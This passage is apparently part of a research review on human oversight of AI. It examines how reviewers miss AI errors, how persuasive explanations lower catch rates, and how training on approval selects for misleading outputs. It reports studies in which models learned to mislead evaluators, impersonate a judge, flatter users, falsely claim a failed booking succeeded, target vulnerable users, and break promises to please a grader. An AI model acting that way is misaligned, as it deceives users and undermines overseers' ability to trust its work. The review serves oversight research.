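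Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a reviewer researches an answer and finds nothing against it. Suppose that research would expose 30% of a system's wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. A reviewer who starts at 75% confidence and finds nothing should then be 81% confident, including in the wrong answers that the research missed. But the reviewer's confidence should drop to zero for the wrong answers that the research exposed, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. Participants' accounts suggest that it rose in the experiment because many of them treated the absence of a contradiction as support for the answer, although a non-expert with 20 minutes might well not have found one. One participant wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

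Confidence in wrong answers rose after research even among the 39 participants who were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer, according to a longer version of *Confirmation bias*. A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers made the other participants less accurate, but the result suggests that the web contained useful evidence, at least for people who knew how to look for it.

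### When a reliable system starts to fail

Doctors bring more knowledge to the task than these participants did, and a medical AI that has worked for months can break without warning. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were still in training. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was an AI system that had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had actually set the recommendations themselves, making 90% correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the second ten, 50% for the third and none for the fourth.

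The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the AI's errors there. Once the AI began to fail, they were more accurate than it was, but less accurate than participants had been on the same recordings before seeing its advice. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned in response to open questions that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

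In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, which should have given participants an extra clue. But the mismatch may also have confused them, which makes the result harder to interpret. The decline was also much steeper than in most real malfunctions. A slower one would presumably be harder to notice, but hospital staff would have other information about the patient and more than ten cases in which to spot a pattern.

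### Rejecting good advice

People don't always defer to the AI. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, participants would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, but they averaged 81%. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong one. In a preliminary experiment for *Confirmation bias*, 192 people who consulted a chatbot got 71% of questions right, while the AI alone got 75%. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions but accept wrong ones that fit those impressions.

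This is not reassuring about oversight, because rejecting more outputs helps only if a larger share of the rejected ones are wrong. In these cases, people rejected good advice while still accepting much of the bad, and the same reviewer can make both mistakes.

The cues that make people suspicious may also be a poor guide to error. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people lost more trust after unhelpful answers that didn't resemble what a person would say than after equally unhelpful answers that did. If future systems make fewer strange mistakes and more plausible ones, they will trigger this suspicion less often.

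An experiment on grading shows that deference can also depend on the direction of the error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

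When the mark was too low, teachers' own marks ended up about 1.4 points from the fair one if they believed a colleague had given it, and about 1.6 points if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. The teachers therefore didn't overcorrect the AI in either case, and they were more willing to accept a harsh mark from the AI than from a colleague. But the label explains only a small part of their failure to correct. Even when they believed a colleague had made the three-point error and had the evidence to correct it in front of them, their marks were still well over a point from the fair one on average.

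### Deciding first

A common proposal is to make reviewers commit to their own verdict before they see the AI's answer, so that they examine the evidence without its influence. Half the participants in the heart-sound trial worked this way, and Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that they would override wrong advice more often. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, that difference on its own could be due to chance, but the trial shows no sign of a benefit.

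The researchers' tentative explanation is that people doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants who decided first were about as accurate on their own in every block, but their confidence in those first answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Two other studies point the same way, though neither tested deciding first against an alternative. Participants in *Confirmation bias* and in all four experiments by Jones and colleagues recorded their own answers before getting any advice, and many abandoned correct ones.

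The first verdicts could still be useful if somebody else counted how often they differed from the AI's. Suppose doctors choosing between two options are right 70% of the time on their own, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with a 90% accurate system in 34% of cases, and with a system that is always wrong in 70% of cases. A hospital that tracked this figure could notice a failing system even if every doctor went on to accept its advice. But the method won't work if reviewers can only guess, because they will then disagree with the system half the time, however accurate it is.

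### Learning the outcome

Feedback is the other main proposal, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues show that it can work quickly when a system is consistently wrong. It is less useful when a system is usually right, because most of the feedback confirms the system's answers. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting its first 20 answers right, so a reviewer could easily learn to trust it completely before seeing it fail.

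One way to reduce missed errors is to plant known errors among the real work and tell reviewers which ones they missed. Wolfe's group tried several remedies for missed rare targets, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that worked was giving people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they got feedback. This also increased false alarms, which would be expected if people had become more willing to report a target but no better at seeing one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having each scan screened twice.

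Outside the laboratory, people rarely get the kind of feedback that helped in these experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't already know. Financial or career advice may take years to show results, and many other things can affect those results. Some questions, such as those about history or politics, may never get a decisive answer.

A system more capable than its reviewers makes the problem worse, because there may be no expert who could supply the right answer. Reviewers could still test some of its work, for example by checking whether a prediction comes true or whether a program runs. For the rest, developers could plant errors they understand and give reviewers feedback on those, which might keep reviewers alert and discourage blind trust. But reviewers would practise only on errors that somebody already knew how to recognise, and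 a good score on those could make everyone more confident that reviewers were catching the others.

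## Whether more persuasive outputs are harder to reject when wrong

People accept wrong answers partly because the AI has a good record, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that its arguments matter too. If more capable models argue better, the miss rate m could rise even among reviewers who have no special trust in AI.

### What makes an output persuasive

Persuasiveness is how far an output moves people towards accepting it, whether or not it is correct. It can come from style, such as fluent and confident wording, or from the reasons and evidence given with an answer. It can also come from conversation, in which a model answers one person's objections and may use what it knows about that person. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared eight methods of measuring persuasiveness on fifteen models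 and found little agreement between the methods, even those that score the same kind of outcome.

To learn whether persuasiveness hides errors, an experimenter has to hold correctness fixed, vary the persuasiveness, and record how often people accept right and wrong outputs separately. For style, this means rewording the same answer. For reasons, it means adding or changing the explanation, and for conversation, letting different persuaders argue for the same answers. Suppose the more persuasive version raises acceptance of right outputs by a and of wrong outputs by b. With a share e of outputs wrong, accuracy then changes by

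(1 − e)·a − e·b

If 30% of outputs are wrong and people accept both correct and wrong outputs five percentage points more often, the accuracy of their decisions rises by two points while their catch rate falls by five. A study that reports only accuracy would show an improvement. Reporting acceptance rates separately for correct and wrong outputs would reveal the drop, and would also show whether people have become worse at telling right from wrong (a lower d′) or just more willing to approve (a higher criterion c).

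### Confident style

Style misleads reviewers when it influences their judgment but isn't a reliable sign of accuracy. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who read fluent, well-structured answers charitably, filling in gaps and explaining away contradictions. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), readers interpret unhedged statements as confident, and raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct.

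*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the risk of people relying on wrong answers by multiplying how often a model's strongly worded answers are wrong by how often people rely on strongly worded answers. For GPT-4o, the result was between 7% and 12%, depending on the language. Reading this as the share of strongly worded answers that are both wrong and accepted assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. A reviewer who can check the content should rely on wrong answers less often.

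In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested whether the visible features of an answer indicate that it is wrong. They took 3,019 short answers that Apple's on-device language model had given with high stated confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. They trained classifiers to identify the wrong answers using only 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, the better classifier would pick out the wrong one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2. A reviewer with only this information who rejected 10% of the right answers would catch about 15% of the wrong ones.

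No people took part in this audit, and the features it measured left out what the answers said. A reader who knows the subject or looks up the answer can judge the content too. The model is also small, and the features revealed slightly more about errors in two similar models, at 59% and 64%. For this model, a reviewer learns almost nothing from how an answer sounds but can learn something by asking the same question again. When Pandey and colleagues used disagreement among five answers to flag errors on trivia questions, the figure rose to 75%.

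### Reasons and explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) comes close to the ideal test. Its 320 participants read a short table of facts about a person and judged whether a student would pass a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They also saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction in all three styles, so the explanations varied while correctness stayed the same.

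The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and lower their accuracy. Accuracy did not change reliably. People did follow the AI more often when it gave an explanation, but this effect was clearest for neutral explanations and weaker for extremely persuasive ones. Some of the extreme explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

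The researchers then looked separately at right and wrong predictions, an analysis they hadn't planned. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right. With explanations, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones, which suggests that they had become worse at telling the two apart. Of the people who read persuasive explanations, 23% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which most reviewers don't. The experiment gives some evidence that explanations lower the catch rate, but little that more persuasive explanations lower it further.

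In that experiment, GPT-4o argued for its own prediction. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) instead studied deliberately misleading explanations. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI verdict and could revise their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

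A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A misleading explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points. Misleading explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports no measurable difference between the two kinds in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so these features probably don't explain the result. The rating scale might explain it, because someone who already rates a false headline 2 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

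Participants noticed some of the bad reasoning. When the AI called a false headline true, belief in the headline was 0.35 points lower if the explanation didn't logically support the verdict than if it did. That is about as much as explanations had added on average. Logical flaws made no significant difference when the AI called a true headline false. Noticing flaws is also likely to protect people less as models get better at reasoning, because a valid argument from a false premise contains no logical flaw to notice. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a misleading explanation.

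### With a source to hand

Reviewers often have something to check an explanation against. An older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), had 80 people judge the truth of claims that others had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw relevant Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5's explanation of why the claim was true or false, both, or a pair of explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5's verdict was right 78% of the time. In the table, d′ and c are rough values calculated from the group averages. Agreement with GPT-3.5's verdict counts as acceptance, even for people who never saw the verdict.

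| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| AI explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.23 |

People who read the explanation were about as accurate overall as people who read the passages (74% and 73%) and took less than half as long. But they caught only 35% of the AI's errors, while people who read the passages judged 54% of the same claims correctly. Compared with no help, the explanation made people better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors because it also made them much more inclined to agree with it.

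Having the passages as well didn't fully undo this. People who saw both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, about as long as those with only the passages, so they probably read them. Their d′ was also about the same, but they caught 43% of the errors, compared with 54% for those with only the passages. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the rest of the table. When people saw arguments for both sides, the catch rate recovered, but they also rejected more correct verdicts, and d′ hardly changed.

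When people had only a wrong explanation and still got the answer right, 41% of the reasons they gave were that the explanation contradicted itself. Better models will presumably contradict themselves less often, so people will have fewer chances to catch errors this way. People who also had the passages mostly relied on those, which can work even when the explanation is consistent.

### Persuasion in conversation

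In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-option questions and didn't allow them to search the web. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either a person earning a bonus for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

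People working alone got 70% right. With Claude, they got 82% right when it argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78% and 62%, so people caught wrong answers about seven points less often with Claude. But the group averages give a d′ (how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) of about 1.1 in all three cases, while the criterion (here, how readily they agree) rises from zero for people working alone to 0.23 with human persuaders and 0.40 with Claude. Persuasion seems to have made people more willing to agree without making right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. This may not hold for every model, since d′ in a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 was about 1.2, compared with 1.4 for people working alone.

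Quiz takers also became harder for Claude to mislead. Their agreement with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while their agreement with its right answers did not clearly fall. Agreement with human persuaders did not fall, whether the persuaders were right or wrong. After people had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they were less likely to follow Claude later. The participants who got no feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues showed no such learning. The quiz takers had been warned that their partner's input might not be helpful, which may have made them quicker to draw conclusions.

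Liu and colleagues suggest that part of Claude's advantage came from emphatic words such as "completely" and "totally", which it used more often than people did. The evidence is only a correlation, and DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

### How persuasive models have become

Newer models are more persuasive than trained people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, which typically lasted 14 minutes. In the first two, AI systems moved people by about 14 points on average, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8. After eight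 hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters moved people by about 10. In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage came from how much it said. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how much opinions changed, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, so emphatic wording didn't explain its advantage here.

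Participants could barely tell which persuaders were inaccurate, which is the more worrying result for oversight. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that their partner had "lied or made things up". They had little time to check, since 37 claims in 14 minutes leaves about 23 seconds for each. People in the Wikipedia experiment took about two and a half minutes to check one claim with the passages already in front of them, so 37 claims would take about an hour and a half at that rate.

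An earlier study from the same group, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that making models more persuasive can make them less accurate. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence made them more persuasive than any other instruction, but also less accurate. The share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would produce 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

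The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An AI trying to convince someone may therefore make errors simply because it says more.

Talking with a model moved people's opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message did, while giving the model information about the person added less than one point. A model may persuade people more by replying to what they say than by knowing who they are.

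### From changed opinions to missed errors

Changing someone's opinion about a policy differs from getting a wrong answer past a reviewer. A policy opinion has no answer key, and a person who moves 14 points after hearing true facts hasn't made a mistake. Participants also had no financial stake in being right and no document to compare the claims with. In a conversation, more claims mainly leave less time to consider each one. A paid reviewer with a source can stop reading the argument and look up a fact, so more claims give that reviewer more chances to find a false one.

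Each experiment on errors covers only part of this situation. Liu and colleagues paid people for correct answers but didn't let them search. Si and colleagues provided sources but tested GPT-3.5. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* could research GPT-4's answers online, but the experiment didn't vary how persuasive those answers were.

These studies suggest that reviewers catch fewer errors when they lack an independent test and an AI gives them reasons or argues with them. Much of the drop seems to come from a greater willingness to agree, which warnings, experience or an opposing argument can partly reverse. There is less evidence that an AI's explanations become more dangerous when it tries harder to persuade, and in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues they did not reliably do so. Persuasiveness should matter little where a test can settle the matter, because the AI's defense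 of a program doesn't change whether the program passes. None of these experiments tested that directly, and a persuasive AI might still talk a reviewer out of running the test.

No published study appears to trace how the catch rate changes from one model generation to the next. The closest evidence concerns opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that ten times as much training computation was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion, but they found no reliable trend among models that companies had trained further in their own ways. There is no way yet to convert those points into missed errors. Studies of errors usually test one or two models, and new models come out before the experiments are finished. In September 2026, *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) was still proposing an experiment that could measure how the catch rate changes. It would give people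 questions too hard to answer unaided, have one AI argue for the right answer and another for the wrong one, and compare the results across models.

Even that design would not fully show how well reviewers reject a model's own mistakes, because the experimenter chooses which answers the AI defends. A model told to defend a wrong answer may argue differently from one that gives a wrong answer by mistake. A stronger model's own mistakes will also probably fall on harder questions, where reviewers have less to check its arguments against.

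## What happens when a model is trained on reviewers' approval

In the experiments described so far, reviewers' verdicts didn't affect the AI's later errors, but during RLHF they do. A reviewer who approves a wrong answer also rewards it, so the model becomes more likely to give similar answers, while the kinds of wrong answer that reviewers reject become rarer. With enough training, most of the remaining errors will be ones that reviewers miss. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no goal of fooling anyone.

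### How training selects for missed errors

Suppose a model can solve half of the problems it gets. Reviewers approve 85% of its correct answers, 20% of its plainly wrong answers, and 70% of its persuasive wrong answers. At first, all its wrong answers are plainly wrong. Training then makes them all persuasive.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 50% |
| Approved answers | 52.5% | 77.5% |
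| Catch rate | 80% | 30% |
| Residual error | 19% | 45% |
| d′ | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Approval has risen by 25 points, although the model solves no more problems than before. The reviewers are just as careful and would still catch 80% of plain errors, but the model no longer makes them.

This depends on half the problems being too hard for the model to solve. If the model could solve them, the same reviewers would reward it for doing so, since they approve correct answers more often than persuasive wrong ones. Training on approval can therefore make a model more accurate on problems it can solve and more misleading on those it can't.

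Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this process mathematically. They were interested in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their result covers any trait an answer can have. In the standard idealised form of RLHF, which balances a high reward against staying close to the original model, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to

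P(answer before training) × exp(β·r)

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose that 10% of the model's wrong answers are persuasive at the start, and that the reward equals the approval rate. On problems the model can't solve, the persuasive share rises to 58% when β is 5 and to 94% when β is 10. The catch rate falls from 75% to 51% and then to 33%.

The formula also shows that training can only amplify a kind of answer that the original model sometimes gives, and that training changes little if the model nearly always answers in the same way. Shapira and colleagues show that even if flawed answers score worse on average, a few with extremely high rewards can come to dominate when the optimisation is strong.

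### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained two small language models, each with 7 billion parameters, and had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

In the first task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One had learned from earlier human verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other from votes on the comparison site Arena.

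In the second task, the model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in a set that averaged 34 tests. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

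The 35 evaluators for the first task were native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten evaluators for the second task were engineering and computer science students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model had produced an output.

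| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false acceptance rates come only from questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't put in less effort, either. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540).

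The original model's wrong arguments often had visible flaws, such as defending one answer and then switching to the other. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and supported wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence that evaluators found more convincing. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One program that passed every test its evaluator wrote passed only 27% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read.

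Recchia and colleagues found that programmers who could test short programs caught 98% of the bugs. But tests protect a reviewer less once the model has been trained to pass similar tests, even if it has never seen the exact ones the reviewer uses.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness then rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false acceptance rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, evaluators often chose "unsure", because nothing had trained the model to make its arguments more convincing. This suggests that the large increases in false acceptance came from flaws in the rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

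The absolute rates are hard to apply elsewhere because evaluators had only three minutes. Most people would need about fifteen minutes to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

### The dispute over the training setup

A more serious doubt concerns how the models were trained. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they had no way to identify the right answer. When the critics reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

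The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and allowed only 384 tokens for a solution, which may have favoured dense programs that people find hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance. This didn't meet their definition of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), which requires accuracy to fall as the reward rises.

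The original study's first author told the critics that the reward model wasn't given the passage because the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics replied that those judges had other information, and that the paper doesn't mention the decision to leave the passage out. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, but the text never discusses the omission.

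The human results are still valid measurements, because the evaluators did have the passage and they accepted more of the trained model's errors. But the experiment is no longer much evidence that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large. It shows what can happen when the reward can't track correctness and the model can seldom answer correctly. On questions that people can answer, a company would treat that as a bug and fix it, but it would be harder to fix if the reviewers were supervising work beyond their own ability.

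The rerun also leaves the catch rate unknown, because the critics covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Their definition of reward hacking wouldn't count the illustration above, in which approval rises and correctness stays the same. Even the model that reached 72% might have made errors that were harder to see. Suppose its false acceptance rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. Reviewers would have approved about 20 wrong answers per 100, down from 24, because the model made far fewer errors. Users would have been better off even though reviewers caught a much smaller share of the errors.

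### When the judge sees everything it needs

More recent work shows that a model can learn to exploit a judge that has all the relevant information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) mainly tested debate as a remedy, but they compared it with training a model alone against a weaker AI judge. The model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge saw each problem and the full written solution. The researchers knew the answers but didn't use them in this training.

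The model's accuracy rose to about 73% and then fell. Its reward kept rising, while the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less and less. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. The model also learned to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

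When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the model learned to exploit the judge sooner. Having the judge compare two solutions, as labelers commonly do in RLHF, also made the problem worse, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

People would probably notice a solution that contained a fake verdict, so we can learn little about human reviewers from these tricks. A company could also update or replace the judge during training, whereas this one never changed. But stopping training at the right moment would be difficult with any judge. The researchers could see accuracy peak because they had the correct answers; otherwise they would have seen only the reward rising.

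### Training on users' approval

Companies can also train models on ratings from users, who often know less about the subject than paid labelers and may not see everything the model did. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had started flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It can't say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

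Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal a problem caused by training on approval.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured a similar effect in a shopping assistant. Customers asked for a feature, and the assistant's information showed that a product had it, lacked it or might have it. After the model was trained for immediate user satisfaction, it claimed the feature for 68% of the products that lacked it, up from 12%, and for 85% of those where it was unknown, up from 21%. With the three cases equally common in the test, the share of these claims that the assistant's information supported fell from 73% to 39%. The researchers separately measured the model's own estimates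 of the facts, which changed much less, so the model seems to have stopped reporting what it knew rather than become more confused about it.

Users may also differ in what they reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, 2% of the users rewarded a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change. Someone who read 20 random conversations would have about a two in three chance of seeing none with any of the 2%.

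Adding a second check sometimes replaced one kind of misconduct with another. In another setting, an assistant tried to make a booking and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

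The results with simulated users don't show how often this would happen with real ones. The researchers also note that paid labelers differ from users because a model usually knows nothing about the labeler who will rate its answer. It can't tailor the answer to that person, so it can learn only tricks that work across labelers on average, which are the ones that exploit labelers' systematic errors.

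### Learning what the grader wants

A model can get high ratings through habits that happened to earn approval in training, without any notion of a grader. It can also work out what the grader wants and do that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader and the developers want the same thing, because the model then behaves just as the developers intend.

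To separate the two, the researchers gave models false beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool on a coding task that they could complete only by breaking the promise.

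| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's influence also grew in trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model followed the grader's supposed preference more often when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

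This evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, with an automated grader. It doesn't show that a model can predict which errors a human reviewer will miss. But a model that could, and that pursued approval in this way, might adapt to a new reviewer without further training. The share of errors a reviewer caught would then depend partly on the model's predictions about the review.

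### Why an earlier catch rate overstates the later one

A model told to argue for a wrong answer uses persuasive skills it already has, and it stops when the instruction is removed. Training on reviewers' approval has effects that persist in the model's ordinary output. It can also teach the model tricks that nobody would have thought to ask for, such as writing programs that pass the simple tests people tend to choose.

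A method that detects deliberate deception may miss these effects. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. Warning reviewers may not help much either. In the persuasion experiments, people seemed mostly to become readier to agree, which a warning can partly reverse. But in the illustration at the start of this section, right and wrong answers become harder to tell apart, so more suspicious reviewers would catch more errors only by also rejecting more correct answers.

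As with the discharge summaries, the overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors. Training on approval shifts that mix towards errors that reviewers miss, so a catch rate measured on the original model will usually be too high for the trained one. In the programming experiment, the catch rate fell from 70% to 52%. For a system that is wrong 20% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 10%, that drop would raise the residual error among accepted answers from about 8% to 12%.

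Testing reviewers on the same planted errors before and after training wouldn't reveal this drop, because the planted errors don't reflect how training changed the model's own errors. Developers would need to collect new errors from the trained model and identify them with a check that played no part in its training. The drop should be small where reviewers already catch nearly every kind of error, because training then has few missed errors to reward. It is likely to be largest where reviewers were weakest to begin with, which is also where an independent check is hardest to find.

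## Whether AI critiques and assistants help people catch more errors

A reviewer might catch an error they would otherwise miss if another AI model pointed it out. The model can write a critique, which is a list of possible flaws in the output. It can also gather evidence, suggest answers, or split a large judgment into smaller ones. In each case, a person makes the final decision.

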